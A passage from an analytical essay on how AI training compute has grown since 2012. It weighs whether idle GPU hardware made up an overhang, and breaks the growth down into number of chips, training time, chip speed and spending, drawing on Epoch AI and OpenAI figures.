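Lohn expected high costs and diminishing returns to keep slowing growth, and found it believable that OpenAI was not training a GPT-5 in 2023. Growth has since slowed less than Lohn expected, and has stayed close to the rate after Epoch AI's bend. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, 24 times as much as GPT-4 had used 28 months earlier, which works out to growth of 3.9 times a year.

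Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The trend in compute for the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold a year. The 4.2-fold and 5-fold estimates cover different models and periods, and their intervals overlap, so the difference isn't evidence of a new acceleration.

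| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 15 systems | 2012–2017 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| Frontier models | 2010–mid-2020 | 6.9 times | 4.3 months |
| Frontier models | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3 times | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models after the bend | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2 times | 5.8 months |
| The same, with the AlphaGo systems | 2018–May 2024 | 3.3 times | 7.0 months |
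| Notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1 times | 5.9 months |
| Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5 times | 3.7 months |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0 times | 5.2 months |
| Five largest language models | 2020–November 2026 | 5 times | 5.2 months |

The largest known training run was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026. It took almost 10^27 operations, more than 50 million times as many as GPT-1, according to Bhatia's *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) traces the number to Epoch AI's estimates.

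The compute used by record-setting models has grown more slowly than the dashboard's figure. GPT-6 Astra used about 3,000 times as much compute as GPT-3, which is growth of 3.6 times a year. Part of the difference is that GPT-3 was nearly three times larger than any earlier language model, so a trend line through the top five starts well below it. The record has also risen slowly of late. GPT-6 Astra used at most twice as much compute as Grok 4, while growth of 5 times a year would have produced about a sevenfold increase by October 2026. One small increase is weak evidence of a lasting slowdown, because the record also stood still for sixteen months before September 2019 and then rose sharply.

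Developers also rarely publish their training compute, so a larger run may exist that nobody outside has estimated. Anthropic gave a rare hint in December 2026, when its chief science officer published a chart of how well the company's models predict text in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion thread about the article, Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total, including reinforcement learning after the main training run. Vladimir Nesov noted in the thread that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Some of the models trained with 10^26 FLOP or less had still advanced the state of the art, so the largest run is no longer a reliable guide to which model is best.

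### Compared with the old trend

If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero, the largest training run in November 2026 would have used about 7 × 10^32 FLOP, roughly 700,000 times as much as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At roughly 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 would take almost 40,000 years to complete that run.

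This comparison exaggerates the slowdown because it combines the highest starting point with the steepest slope. If the surge had continued from ResNeXt-101 at the more cautious doubling times of 4.5 to 5.3 months, training compute would reach between 5 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^28 FLOP by November 2026, eight and a half years later. That is 5 to 60 times the compute of the largest known run. Training compute doubled every 4.7 months from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 and about every six months from ResNeXt-101 to GPT-6 Astra, so yearly growth fell from nearly sixfold to fourfold. This is a much smaller drop for an overhang to explain than the one Lyzhov saw.

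## How much usable computing power stood idle in 2012?

If the surge drew on a stock of idle computing power, that stock must already have existed when the surge began. Nvidia made the two graphics chips that trained AlexNet, and in November 2012 it counted more than 415 million chips that could run general-purpose programs. That total does not measure how many chips anyone could have used to train a single model. Depending on what counts as usable, a training run in 2012 could have been anywhere from about 30 times to more than 10,000 times the size of AlexNet's.

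### A by-product of video games

Gamers paid for most of this hardware. NVIDIA's *2011 Annual Review* (2011) put sales of GeForce, its line of gaming GPUs, at more than a billion over 12 years. For much of that time the chips were awkward to use for anything but graphics, because programmers had to write each calculation as a drawing task. Nvidia changed this with CUDA, a set of tools for writing general programs for its GPUs, which it introduced in November 2006 and released as a public test version in February 2007. In the announcement, published in PC Perspective as *NVIDIA® CUDA(TM) UNLEASHES POWER OF GPU COMPUTING* (2007), Nvidia promised access to "virtually any developer" through the common programming language C.

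From then on, a new gaming card was also a small parallel computer. *Nvidia's CUDA is Already 5 Years Old* (Gruener, 2011) reports that Nvidia sold more than 350 million CUDA-capable GPUs in the first five years. A year later, Nvidia's press release *70 Leading Applications Add Support for GPU Accelerators* (2012) gave an installed base of 415 million. That figure looks more like a running total of sales, in which case it includes weak laptop chips and cards that people had already thrown away.

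Quarterly sales are a more reliable measure. *Graphics add-in board shipments crash from last quarter* (Dow, 2013) reported that Nvidia shipped 9.5 million graphics boards in the last three months of 2012, which was a bad quarter. If the average board was a third as fast as each of the GTX 580s used to train AlexNet and ran at one-third utilisation, that quarter's boards together could have done all of AlphaGo Zero's training, including self-play, in a little over a day.

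Nobody could have combined millions of home computers for such a job, but a laboratory that wanted 200 graphics cards, a hundred times as many as AlexNet used, needed only about 0.002% of one quarter's supply. By 2020, according to Andy Jones's figures, scaling GPT-3 up a hundredfold would have taken all of Nvidia's data-centre sales for a quarter.

Price was not a major obstacle either. The gaming cards that Nvidia launched in 2012 cost between $99 and $999, according to its *2013 Annual Review* (2013). The GTX 580 launched at about $500 in 2010, so AlexNet's two cards cost roughly $1,000.

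Researchers in other fields were already using GPUs. By May 2012, people had downloaded CUDA 1.5 million times and more than 560 universities taught it, according to SlashGear's *NVIDIA's Jen-Hsung Huang Shows Explosive Growth Of CUDA At GTC 2012* (2012). That is still only about one download for every 280 chips. In November, six weeks after AlexNet's win, NVIDIA said that more than 200 applications could use its GPUs. It grouped its examples under headings such as oil and gas, weather forecasting and defence, with no separate heading for machine learning.

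### Training on GPUs before AlexNet

A few machine learning researchers had started using GPUs before CUDA existed. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) trained a two-layer network more than three times as fast on a GPU as on a Pentium 4. Chellapilla, Puri and Simard did the same in 2006 with convolutional networks, the type AlexNet belongs to, for reading documents. A threefold gain hardly justified programming in graphics commands, since ordinary processors improving at the pace of Moore's law would have matched it in about three years.

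With CUDA the gain became much larger. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) compared a GTX 280 gaming card with a dual-core processor on deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network that learns from unlabelled data. Across networks of several sizes, the card was between 12 and 72 times faster, with the largest gain on the biggest network. Training a network with 45 million parameters on a million examples took 29 minutes on the card and more than a day on the processor. On a different design, which needed many small calculations instead of a few large ones, the card was only about ten times faster.

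In 2009, Raina and colleagues could train a deep belief network with about 100 million parameters in around a day on a single gaming card. The published networks they listed had between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, so theirs was more than 25 times the size of the largest.

In 2010, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues beat every earlier result on a standard test of reading handwritten digits (*Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*). They used plain back-propagation, which they called "ancient", on GPUs that ran it more than 40 times as fast as standard processors. Each network needed over 10^15 weight updates. At up to 5 billion updates a second, training took at least two days on a GPU, compared with about three months on an ordinary processor. They suggested that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. By September 2010 there was enough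 of this work for a student survey, *Implementing Neural Networks on GPU Hardware* (Gauntt, 2010), which described GPUs as "cheap, ubiquitous".

Few people followed, partly because simply converting existing code wasted most of the card's speed. Raina and colleagues found that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds, of which the arithmetic took 0.5%. The rest was spent moving numbers between the computer's main memory and the card. To get a 70-fold gain, they had to keep all the parameters on the card and reorganise the algorithm around its memory. The history of dedicated hardware for machine learning was also discouraging. Steinkraus and colleagues began their paper by warning that such hardware usually ends in disaster, because it is expensive, soon obsolete and short of good software. They thought GPUs would be different because every PC already had one, but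 a researcher with limited time might reasonably have waited to see whether they were right.

Low expectations probably mattered more. Raina and colleagues noted that simple models beat complex ones at some language tasks only because they could learn from orders of magnitude more data. Someone who knew this in 2009 had good reason to stay with simple models on ordinary processors. Good results on handwritten digits were also only modestly persuasive, since other methods already read them well. AlexNet beat the runner-up by more than ten percentage points on ordinary photographs, which was much harder to ignore.

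The few early adopters are visible in the data. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute began growing faster around 2010, with no visible jump at AlexNet. Their trend for earlier systems had reached about 2 × 10^14 FLOP by then and, if continued, would have reached about 6 × 10^14 by September 2012. AlexNet used roughly 800 times that. Its two graphics cards, each equivalent to perhaps 50 ordinary processors, account for a factor of 100, and longer training probably supplied much of the rest. AlexNet was larger than a typical system of its time, so the comparison somewhat overstates how far typical systems had risen above the earlier trend. Still, a good part of the catch-up to available hardware happened before the period that OpenAI's 300,000-fold figure covers.

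### Google's thousand machines

In the summer of 2012, the best-known large neural network did not use GPUs. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) described a Google network with a billion connections that learned from 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total. Google trained at this scale because, according to the paper, researchers usually shrank their datasets and networks until training took a practical amount of time, and this kept the networks from learning high-level features such as faces.

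Within a year, Coates, Huval and colleagues had trained a network of similar design on three machines with four GTX 680s each (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013), so 12 gaming cards did the work of Google's 16,000 cores. The network had 1.8 billion parameters, and its best single unit distinguished faces from other images with 88% accuracy, compared with 65% for guessing. Andrew Ng co-wrote this paper, the Google paper and the 2009 paper with Raina, which suggests that few people were working on the problem.

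The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) repeated Wired's estimate that Google's equipment cost around $1 million and the GPU system around $20,000. The lower figure presumably covers only the three-machine version. Coates and colleagues also built a 16-machine version with 64 cards, and $20,000 would have covered only about $300 per card, with nothing left for the computers.

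The fiftyfold saving partly reflects how badly the big cluster suited the job. Epoch AI estimates that training the Google network took 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP, barely more than AlexNet. Over three days, that averages 2.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than the listed top speed of two GTX 580s. If the estimate is about right, each of Google's cores averaged about 140 million operations a second. A processor core of that time ran at more than two billion cycles a second, so most of the cluster's capacity went unused even during training.

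GPUs in separate machines had a similar problem. Coates and colleagues at Stanford estimated that copying one card's worth of parameters to another machine over an ordinary office network would take at least eight seconds, while the card needed only milliseconds per image. They therefore linked their machines with InfiniBand, a fast type of connection common in supercomputers. The cards were also hard to program. The group's first version of a key calculation ran at 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of more than a trillion.

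With all 64 cards, Coates and colleagues could train a network of 11 billion parameters in about three days. It did worse than the smaller network, scoring 86.5% on faces instead of 88.2%, and 69.4% on cats instead of 73.0%. They thought networks of this size might need new algorithms.

The team's calculations ran at roughly 0.8 trillion FLOP/s per card, so the full cluster could have done at most 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP in three days, nearly 30 times AlexNet's training compute. This is a sensible low estimate of the room for growth, because a skilled team had run one network on that much hardware using parts anyone could buy, even though the extra size brought no benefit yet.

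### Titan as an upper bound

For a high estimate, take the fastest computer in the world. In November 2012 this was Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It had 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs on a fast network, and according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2012), it reached 17.59 petaflop/s on Linpack, the benchmark that ranks supercomputers. Dividing training compute by that speed gives the time Titan would have needed for some well-known models:

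| System | Year | Petaflop/s-days | Time on Titan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.0058 | 28 seconds |
| Xception | 2016 | 5.0 | 7 hours |
| Google's translation system | 2016 | 79 | 4.5 days |
| AlphaGo Zero, with self-play | 2017 | 1,860 | 106 days |
| ResNeXt-101 | 2018 | 101 | 5.7 days |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3,600 | 204 days |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5.8 million | 900 years |

In the five and a half days it took to train AlexNet, Titan could have done about 17,000 times as much arithmetic as the training used. Training compute grew 18,500-fold from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, the more cautious measure of the surge, so a machine that already existed in 2012 could have done nearly all the arithmetic that ResNeXt-101 required.

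These times mix two kinds of arithmetic. Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, while researchers trained neural networks with 32-bit ones, which the K20X handled about three times as fast. But training usually achieves lower utilisation than Linpack, so the two corrections partly cancel out. At 32-bit speed and one-third utilisation, AlphaGo Zero would have taken about 75 days instead of 106.

The larger difficulty is that nobody in 2012 could have spread an image-recognition network over 18,688 chips. According to OpenAI, most results from 2012 to 2014 used between one and eight GPUs, because few groups had the infrastructure for more. Training by self-play would have been much easier to divide among chips, but nobody had yet invented AlphaGo Zero, which relied on it.

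Titan was also expensive, and it was not idle. The contract to upgrade an existing supercomputer into Titan was worth more than $97 million, according to R&D World's *Cray Building $97 Million Supercomputer for U.S* (2011). It did not finish its acceptance tests until June 2013, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Titan Completes Acceptance Testing* (2013). Much of its time was open to any research team whose proposal passed peer review, according to Davies's *The Tennessee Titan* (2012). The laboratory planned to use it for materials research, nuclear energy, combustion and climate science. A long training run would have displaced some of that work, and reviewers in 2012 would have wanted a justification for it.

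Even one thousandth of Titan's time for a year, though, comes to 6.4 petaflop/s-days, enough to train AlexNet 1,100 times. If the contract price is spread over five years, that share cost about $20,000, not counting electricity. Other supercomputers had GPUs too. China's Tianhe-1A already had 7,100 Nvidia GPUs in 2010, and by May 2012 the company's chips were in 35 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, according to insideHPC's *Hybrid Computing’s Radical Growth* (2012).

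### Did the AI winters cause the gap?

One intuitive explanation for the gap is the AI winters, the periods in the 1970s and from the late 1980s when funding and interest collapsed. On this account, computers kept improving while hardly anyone trained neural networks on them, and after AlexNet researchers rushed to use the computing power that had become available.

The record of training compute gives little support to the idea that a hardware overhang built up before 2012. In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI extended its chart back to the perceptron, an early neural network, and found that training compute doubled every two years from 1959 to 2012. AI winters and booms seemed to have had little effect. Sevilla and colleagues found a similar doubling time of 21 months, with an interval of 17 to 29 months, using 19 systems from between 1952 and 2010.

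A two-year doubling time roughly matches the pace at which chips improved, so over five decades, researchers building notable systems used about as much computing power as a steady budget would buy. If the AI winters had held training compute back, it should have fallen behind the hardware and then caught up when funding returned.

The evidence is thin, however. OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude with these older systems. At a two-year doubling time, tenfold growth takes more than six years, so the error on a single point could hide a stall of several years. The chart also follows notable systems without showing how many groups produced them. The AI winters may well have mattered by leaving few people able to write neural network software for GPUs in 2007.

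A gap could have opened even without an AI winter. Raina and colleagues pointed out that by 2009 single processors were running into a limit on power, and manufacturers were adding more cores instead of making each one faster. Programs that ran their instructions in order gained little from the extra cores. The biggest machines grew by adding processors, so their speed increased faster than that of the computer on a researcher's desk. Titan's predecessor Jaguar, the world's fastest computer in November 2009, had a top speed of 2.3 petaflop/s. Three years later, Titan's top speed was more than 27 petaflop/s, a 12-fold increase, while Moore's law would have given less than a threefold increase over the same period.

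These two machines from one laboratory are only an example, but the mechanism is general. If researchers keep buying one good computer each while the world's stock of parallel hardware multiplies, each will use a shrinking share of that stock, even if their funding is healthy. The overhang explanation therefore doesn't depend on the AI winters.

### Was hardware that nobody knew how to use really available?

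A sceptic could accept all these figures and still deny that there was an overhang, on the grounds that hardware nobody can use is not really available. In 2012 nobody knew how to train one network on thousands of chips, or what to do with a network that large. The disappointing 11-billion-parameter network is good evidence for this view. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, counts new software that lets AI use more hardware in parallel as one of the main ways that software contributes to progress, and gives the system behind Google's 16,000-core network as an example. On that reading, the surge was a series of inventions, and idle chips do not explain it.

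If researchers in 2008 had received a shipment of modern AI chips without any instructions, they might still have needed many years to arrive at something like GPT-3. If they had received only the instructions, they could perhaps have built a cluster from the GPUs of the day and trained a small language model within a year or two. Both guesses are contestable, but if they are right, knowledge was scarcer than hardware. That would support the sceptic's case about what set the pace, but it would also mean there was an overhang, since the chips needed to apply the instructions were already on sale.

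Every hardware overhang involves some missing software or know-how, because otherwise people would already be using the hardware. The important comparison is between the time needed to supply the missing part and the time needed to make more chips. The first step took very little time. Raina and colleagues had published a workable method for a single gaming card three years before AlexNet, and the Stanford group had its 64-card cluster running within a year of AlexNet, using off-the-shelf parts. Researchers could not run one training job on thousands of chips until 2016 or 2017, and then only for some kinds of work.

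The stock of chips still affected how fast training compute grew. Because GPUs were plentiful in 2012, each new method for using more of them could take effect almost at once. If they had been scarce, the same inventions would have raised training compute only as fast as factories could make more GPUs. The Stanford cluster had room for a 30-fold increase, and Titan had room for a 17,000-fold increase, nearly 600 times as much. The chips for that further growth existed in 2012, but researchers still had to learn how to make them work together on a single model.

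## Did the growth come from better chips, more chips or more money?

Between AlexNet and the largest GPU runs of 2016, most of the growth in training compute came from using more chips at once. AlexNet trained for 5.5 days on two GPUs with a top speed of 1.58 teraflop/s (trillion FLOP/s) each. Google's Neural Architecture Search of November 2016 ran for 28 days on 800 GPUs with a top speed of 4.2 teraflop/s. OpenAI assumed the same utilisation for both, so it cancels out in the comparison:

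(800 / 2) × (4.2 / 1.58) × (28 / 5.5) ≈ 5,400

That is 400 times as many chips, each 2.7 times as fast, running for 5.1 times as long. Because these factors multiply, counting doublings is the fairest way to compare them. The extra chips contributed 8.6 doublings, the longer run 2.3 and the faster chips 1.4. The number of chips accounts for about 70% of the growth, and chip speed for 11%.

Other runs on OpenAI's list show a similar pattern:

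| Run | Date | Chips | Teraflop/s per chip | Days | Compute relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 2 | 1.58 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Seq2Seq | September 2014 | 8 | 3.5 | 10 | 16 |
| Deep Speech 2 | December 2015 | 16 | 6 | 5 | 42 |
| Xception | October 2016 | 120 | 4.25 | 30 | 880 |
| Neural Architecture Search | November 2016 | 800 | 4.2 | 28 | 5,400 |

Deep Speech 2's total reflects higher utilisation, 50% instead of 33%. For Xception, OpenAI counted 60 Nvidia K80 cards at 8.5 teraflop/s, but each card holds two chips (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). The increase in the number of processors explains 60% of Xception's growth over AlexNet if we count chips, or half if we count cards.

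### AlphaGo Zero's chips

AlphaGo Zero is harder to break down because DeepMind did not publish how many machines played its training games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* put the number at 6,380 TPUs for the three-day run, and its cost estimate for the 40-day run implies about 5,700.

Those numbers are plausible. Two months later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that they had used 5,000 TPUs to generate games for AlphaZero. A chart from DeepMind (2017) lists only four TPUs for AlphaGo Zero, but those are the TPUs it used to play matches after training.

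With 5,700 TPUs, AlphaGo Zero used about 2,850 times as many chips as AlexNet for 7.3 times as long, which multiplies to roughly 21,000. OpenAI's total is 320,000 times AlexNet's, so each TPU must have done about 15 times as much work per second as one of AlexNet's GPUs. On paper it could do far more. Google's first TPU had a top speed of 92 trillion operations a second, 58 times that of a GTX 580, so its utilisation would have been only about 9%. (The higher operation count for the 29 million games gives about 18%.)

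Low utilisation is plausible, since the program had to evaluate some positions before it could choose which ones to examine next. A Facebook estimate also suggests that the TPUs were far from fully used. *Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, by Tian, Zitnick and colleagues, estimated that one GPU would need 15.5 years to generate the 4.9 million games of the shorter run. At that rate, about 1,900 GPUs could have generated them in three days. That is fewer than a third of the inferred number of TPUs, although Facebook may have based its estimate on a newer GPU.

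Even for AlphaGo Zero, the number of chips accounts for more than 60% of the growth, and faster work per chip accounts for about a fifth. Counting the TPU's operations as FLOPs is also generous, because its 92 trillion operations per second were on 8-bit integers, while nearly all training at the time used floating-point numbers. Google had designed the chip for inference. It suited self-play, because playing a game is inference, but DeepMind used GPUs to adjust the weights.

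### How researchers learned to use more chips

Until 2014, few projects used more than eight GPUs. This was a natural stopping point because one server held about that many. The servers that Jouppi and colleagues tested, for example, held up to four K80 cards, each with two GPUs. Using more GPUs meant sending results between servers over a network.

The usual way to do that was data parallelism. Every chip holds a copy of the network, and each training step then goes as follows:

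1. The software divides a batch of examples among the chips.
2. Each chip runs its share forward and backward through its copy, which gives a set of proposed changes to the weights.
3. The chips exchange these changes and average them.
4. Every chip applies the same average, so the copies stay identical for the next step.

Step 2 gets faster with more chips, but step 3 does not. If one chip needs a time T to process a batch, and exchanging results takes a time c, then N chips need roughly:

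time per step = T / N + c

Suppose T is one second and c is 0.05 seconds. Ten chips finish a step in 0.15 seconds, nearly seven times as fast as one. A hundred chips take 0.06 seconds, so ten times the hardware makes training only 2.5 times as fast. Adding more chips can never make training more than 20 times as fast as on one chip. If c, the exchange time, fell to 0.005 seconds, 100 chips would be 67 times as fast as one. Faster interconnects, the links between chips, therefore matter as much as the chips themselves in large runs.

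Researchers can also give every chip a full load by making the whole batch larger. Each step then needs more arithmetic but hardly more time, and training should need fewer steps. A larger batch helps because its average change to the weights is a less noisy estimate of the change the full dataset would give. Once the estimate is good, however, adding examples barely improves it, so the network learns little more per step even though the chips are fully loaded.

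From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100 GPUs. OpenAI thought these projects had little reason to use more because data parallelism gave diminishing returns.

Part of the limit came from training technique. In June 2017, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues at Facebook trained an image-recognition network called ResNet-50 in one hour on 256 GPUs (*Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*). They used batches of 8,192 images, 32 times the usual size, with no loss of accuracy. Their main rule was to increase the size of each weight adjustment in proportion to the batch size. Doing this from the first step made training unstable, so they started with small adjustments and increased them gradually. Accuracy fell when batches were much larger than 8,192 images.

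McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues gave a more general account of the limit in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (December 2018). Let S be the number of steps needed to reach a given performance and E the number of examples processed on the way. Each has a minimum, and they found that the two trade off roughly as follows:

(S / S_min − 1) × (E / E_min − 1) = 1

With small batches, a developer can process only 10% more examples than the minimum but must take 11 times the minimum number of steps. Processing twice the minimum number of examples cuts this to twice the minimum number of steps. The steps can't be halved again, and getting within 10% of the minimum would take 11 times the minimum number of examples. The batch size at which both steps and examples are twice their minimum ranged from tens of thousands of images for image recognition to millions of observations for agents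 playing Dota 2. The number of chips a run could use therefore depended on the task, and harder tasks could generally use more.

Facebook's result also shows that parallel training does not by itself increase training compute. Training ResNet-50 on 256 GPUs took an hour but needed about the same number of operations as before. Parallel training made it possible to train a larger model in a month, but someone still had to want a model that large and pay for it.

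The biggest runs of 2016 and 2017 mostly avoided the limit by splitting the work into separate jobs. Neural Architecture Search trained 12,800 small networks, each of which took an average of 42 GPU-hours and less than half as much computation as AlexNet. Its 800-GPU run was therefore closer to thousands of small experiments, with a program choosing the next ones, than to a single network spread over 800 chips.

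Self-play, which OpenAI lists as "expert iteration", worked in a similar way. A search through possible moves finds better play than the network would choose alone, and the network then learns to imitate the search. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 TPUs to play AlphaZero's games and 64 newer ones to train it, so 99% of the chips only played games. They adjusted AlphaGo Zero's weights on 64 GPUs, a number that would have been unremarkable in 2015.

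The number of chips training one network grew from two in 2012 to perhaps 256 in 2017, a factor of about 128. The larger factors above, 400 and 2,850, came from tasks that hardly needed their chips to communicate.

### What a dollar bought

More chips and longer runs both cost money, so "more chips" and "more money" largely describe the same growth. Training compute could have grown without more spending only if the price of compute fell, and it fell slowly.

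The price-performance of GPUs doubled about every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), which is a fourfold gain over five years. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have given just under sixfold. Carey used a slower recent trend, tenfold every 12 years, which gives a factor of 2.6. The differences between these rates matter little when the growth to be explained is a factor in the thousands.

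The largest projects may not have gained even that much. The standard way to estimate the cost of a training run is to multiply the price of the hardware by the fraction of its working life that the run uses. Epoch AI assumes a working life of two years, so AlexNet's 5.5 days on about $1,000 worth of graphics cards cost roughly $7.50, excluding electricity and the rest of the computer. That is 6.6 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar.

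Epoch AI estimates that training Google's 2016 translation system cost about $300,000. Dividing OpenAI's compute figure by this cost gives 2.3 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar, about a third of AlexNet's figure. OpenAI's guess about the amount of training data does not affect the comparison, since a larger run would cost proportionately more. Epoch AI thinks the biggest buyers probably paid about half the reported prices, but even then Google would have got less computation per dollar in 2016 than AlexNet's developers did in 2012.

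This is because AlexNet ran on gaming cards and Google's system ran on chips sold for data centres. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's data-centre GPUs offered about 2.5 times less speed per dollar than the general trend, while the gaming cards that other researchers used matched it. Some of the premium was probably just Nvidia's pricing. But data-centre chips could also exchange data faster, which is very important for a large training run but isn't counted in FLOP/s per dollar. Google also insisted on memory that detects and corrects errors. According to Jouppi and colleagues, this ruled out Nvidia's Maxwell chips, the generation that Deep Speech 2 used.

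Between these two runs, better chips made training faster but not cheaper per operation. The total cost grew by a larger factor than the compute did.

### Spending on training runs

Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training run for 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. It divided each system's training compute by the number of operations a dollar would buy at the time:

cost = training compute / (price-performance × utilisation × hardware lifetime)

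Training costs grew about threefold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude; 90% interval 2.3- to 3.6-fold). On the fitted trend, a typical notable system cost two cents to train in mid-2009 and $80,000 in mid-2022. By subtraction, rising spending accounts for roughly four-fifths of the growth in compute and cheaper hardware for the rest. According to later data from Epoch AI, training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, also mostly because of higher spending.

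For large-scale systems from late 2015 onwards, costs grew much more slowly than for systems in general, by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about 1.6-fold (interval 1.3 to 2.5). This estimate is based on only 25 systems, though, and Epoch AI acknowledges that the two AlphaGo outliers near the start of the sample flatten the trend. It also points out that costs for the largest systems cannot grow more slowly than costs in general for long, or ordinary systems would overtake them.

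The record-setting runs give some evidence that growth in spending really did pause. AlphaGo Zero, at an estimated $1.5 million, remained the most expensive run in the dataset for about four years, until Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia, at $2.1 million. A second set of estimates uses the prices of the actual Nvidia chips, so it leaves out systems trained on TPUs. In that set, Google's translation system held the record from September 2016 until May 2020, when GPT-3 cost about four times as much, at $1.1 million. That is slow growth for this field. The $5 million usually given for GPT-3 is closer to what it would have cost to rent the chips. But AlphaGo Zero and the translation system were both unusually expensive for their time.

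Spending has since grown faster. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that OpenAI's total spending on compute is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. Those totals include serving customers as well as training, so they are not directly comparable with the cost of a single training run.

### Why estimates of AlphaGo Zero's cost differ

Published estimates for AlphaGo Zero range from $1.5 million to $35 million, mostly because they price different things:

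| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $35.4 million | Renting the TPUs for the 40-day run at Google's public hourly rate |
| Up to $35 million | Buying hardware that DeepMind also used for other projects |
| $3–10 million | Google's likely internal cost for the final run, plus earlier experiments |
| $1.5 million | The final run's share of hardware costs at average GPU prices |

The first figure comes from *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?*, which multiplied TPU-hours by $6.50. The same method gives $3.0 million for the three-day run. It estimates what an outsider would have paid to repeat the work, but even that estimate is probably too high. Google charged $6.50 an hour for a second-generation board with four chips, while AlphaGo Zero used single first-generation chips that nobody could rent.

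Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told Wired in 2017 that the hardware had cost the company as much as $35 million. This second figure matches the first almost by accident, because buying a machine is very different from renting one for 40 days. Spread over two years, the $35 million comes to about $1.9 million for 40 days of use.

Carey divided the rental price by ten to estimate Google's internal costs, which gives about $3 million for the final run. The range of $3 million to $10 million allows for experiments before that run. Carey used $10 million to project future costs, partly because the purchase price suggested the whole project might have cost more.

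Epoch AI got $1.5 million by applying the formula above and treating a TPU as an average GPU. It considers this figure too low and thinks the true cost was probably at least half of $35 million. That seems hard to justify for the final run alone, since it would count half the price of machines that DeepMind shared between projects as the cost of 40 days of training. It is more reasonable as the cost of the entire AlphaGo Zero effort, including months of development.

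The best guess for the cost of the final run is therefore $2 million to $3 million, on the same basis as AlexNet's $7.50. That is about 300,000 times as much, close to the increase in OpenAI's compute figure. Any advantages the TPU had do not appear to have lowered the cost per operation much, but the TPU price is too uncertain to say more.

### The breakdown since 2018

After 2018, the number of chips contributed less to the growth. Epoch AI fitted separate trends for frontier models and found that, between 2018 and its latest data, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year (80% interval 1.50 to 1.91), training time by 1.53 (1.37 to 1.71) and speed per chip by 1.41 (1.36 to 1.48). Developers do not always report all three numbers, so the trends come from slightly different sets of models and multiply to a little less than the 4.2-fold yearly growth in training compute.

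The earlier runs can be put on the same yearly footing:

| Growth per year | AlexNet to Xception | AlexNet to Neural Architecture Search | Frontier models since 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2.8 times | 4.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Training time | 1.5 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Speed per chip | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| Training compute | 5.4 times | 8.2 times | 4.2 times |

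Training times lengthened at the same rate before 2017 and after 2018, and chip speeds improved slightly faster in the later period. Nearly all of the difference in compute growth between the two periods came from the number of chips. Using more chips accounted for 60 to 70% of the growth before 2017 and about 40% after 2018, or 48% among the five largest models.

The first two columns each compare only two runs, while the third is a regression, so the exact values should be treated with some caution. But a longer comparison also shows that growth in the number of chips slowed sharply. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* compares the 800 GPUs used for Neural Architecture Search with the 16,384 that Meta used for its language model Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The number of chips rose 400-fold in the four years before 2016 and 20-fold in the eight years after.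 Part of the difference comes from counting the architecture search as one run. If we start from Xception's 120 chips instead, the number grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year up to Llama, still well below the earlier 2.8.

Utilisation played little part. It improved by about 10% a year among the 22 models with estimates, and Epoch AI left it out of the breakdown because the sample was small. Longer training has remained important. According to Epoch AI, training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

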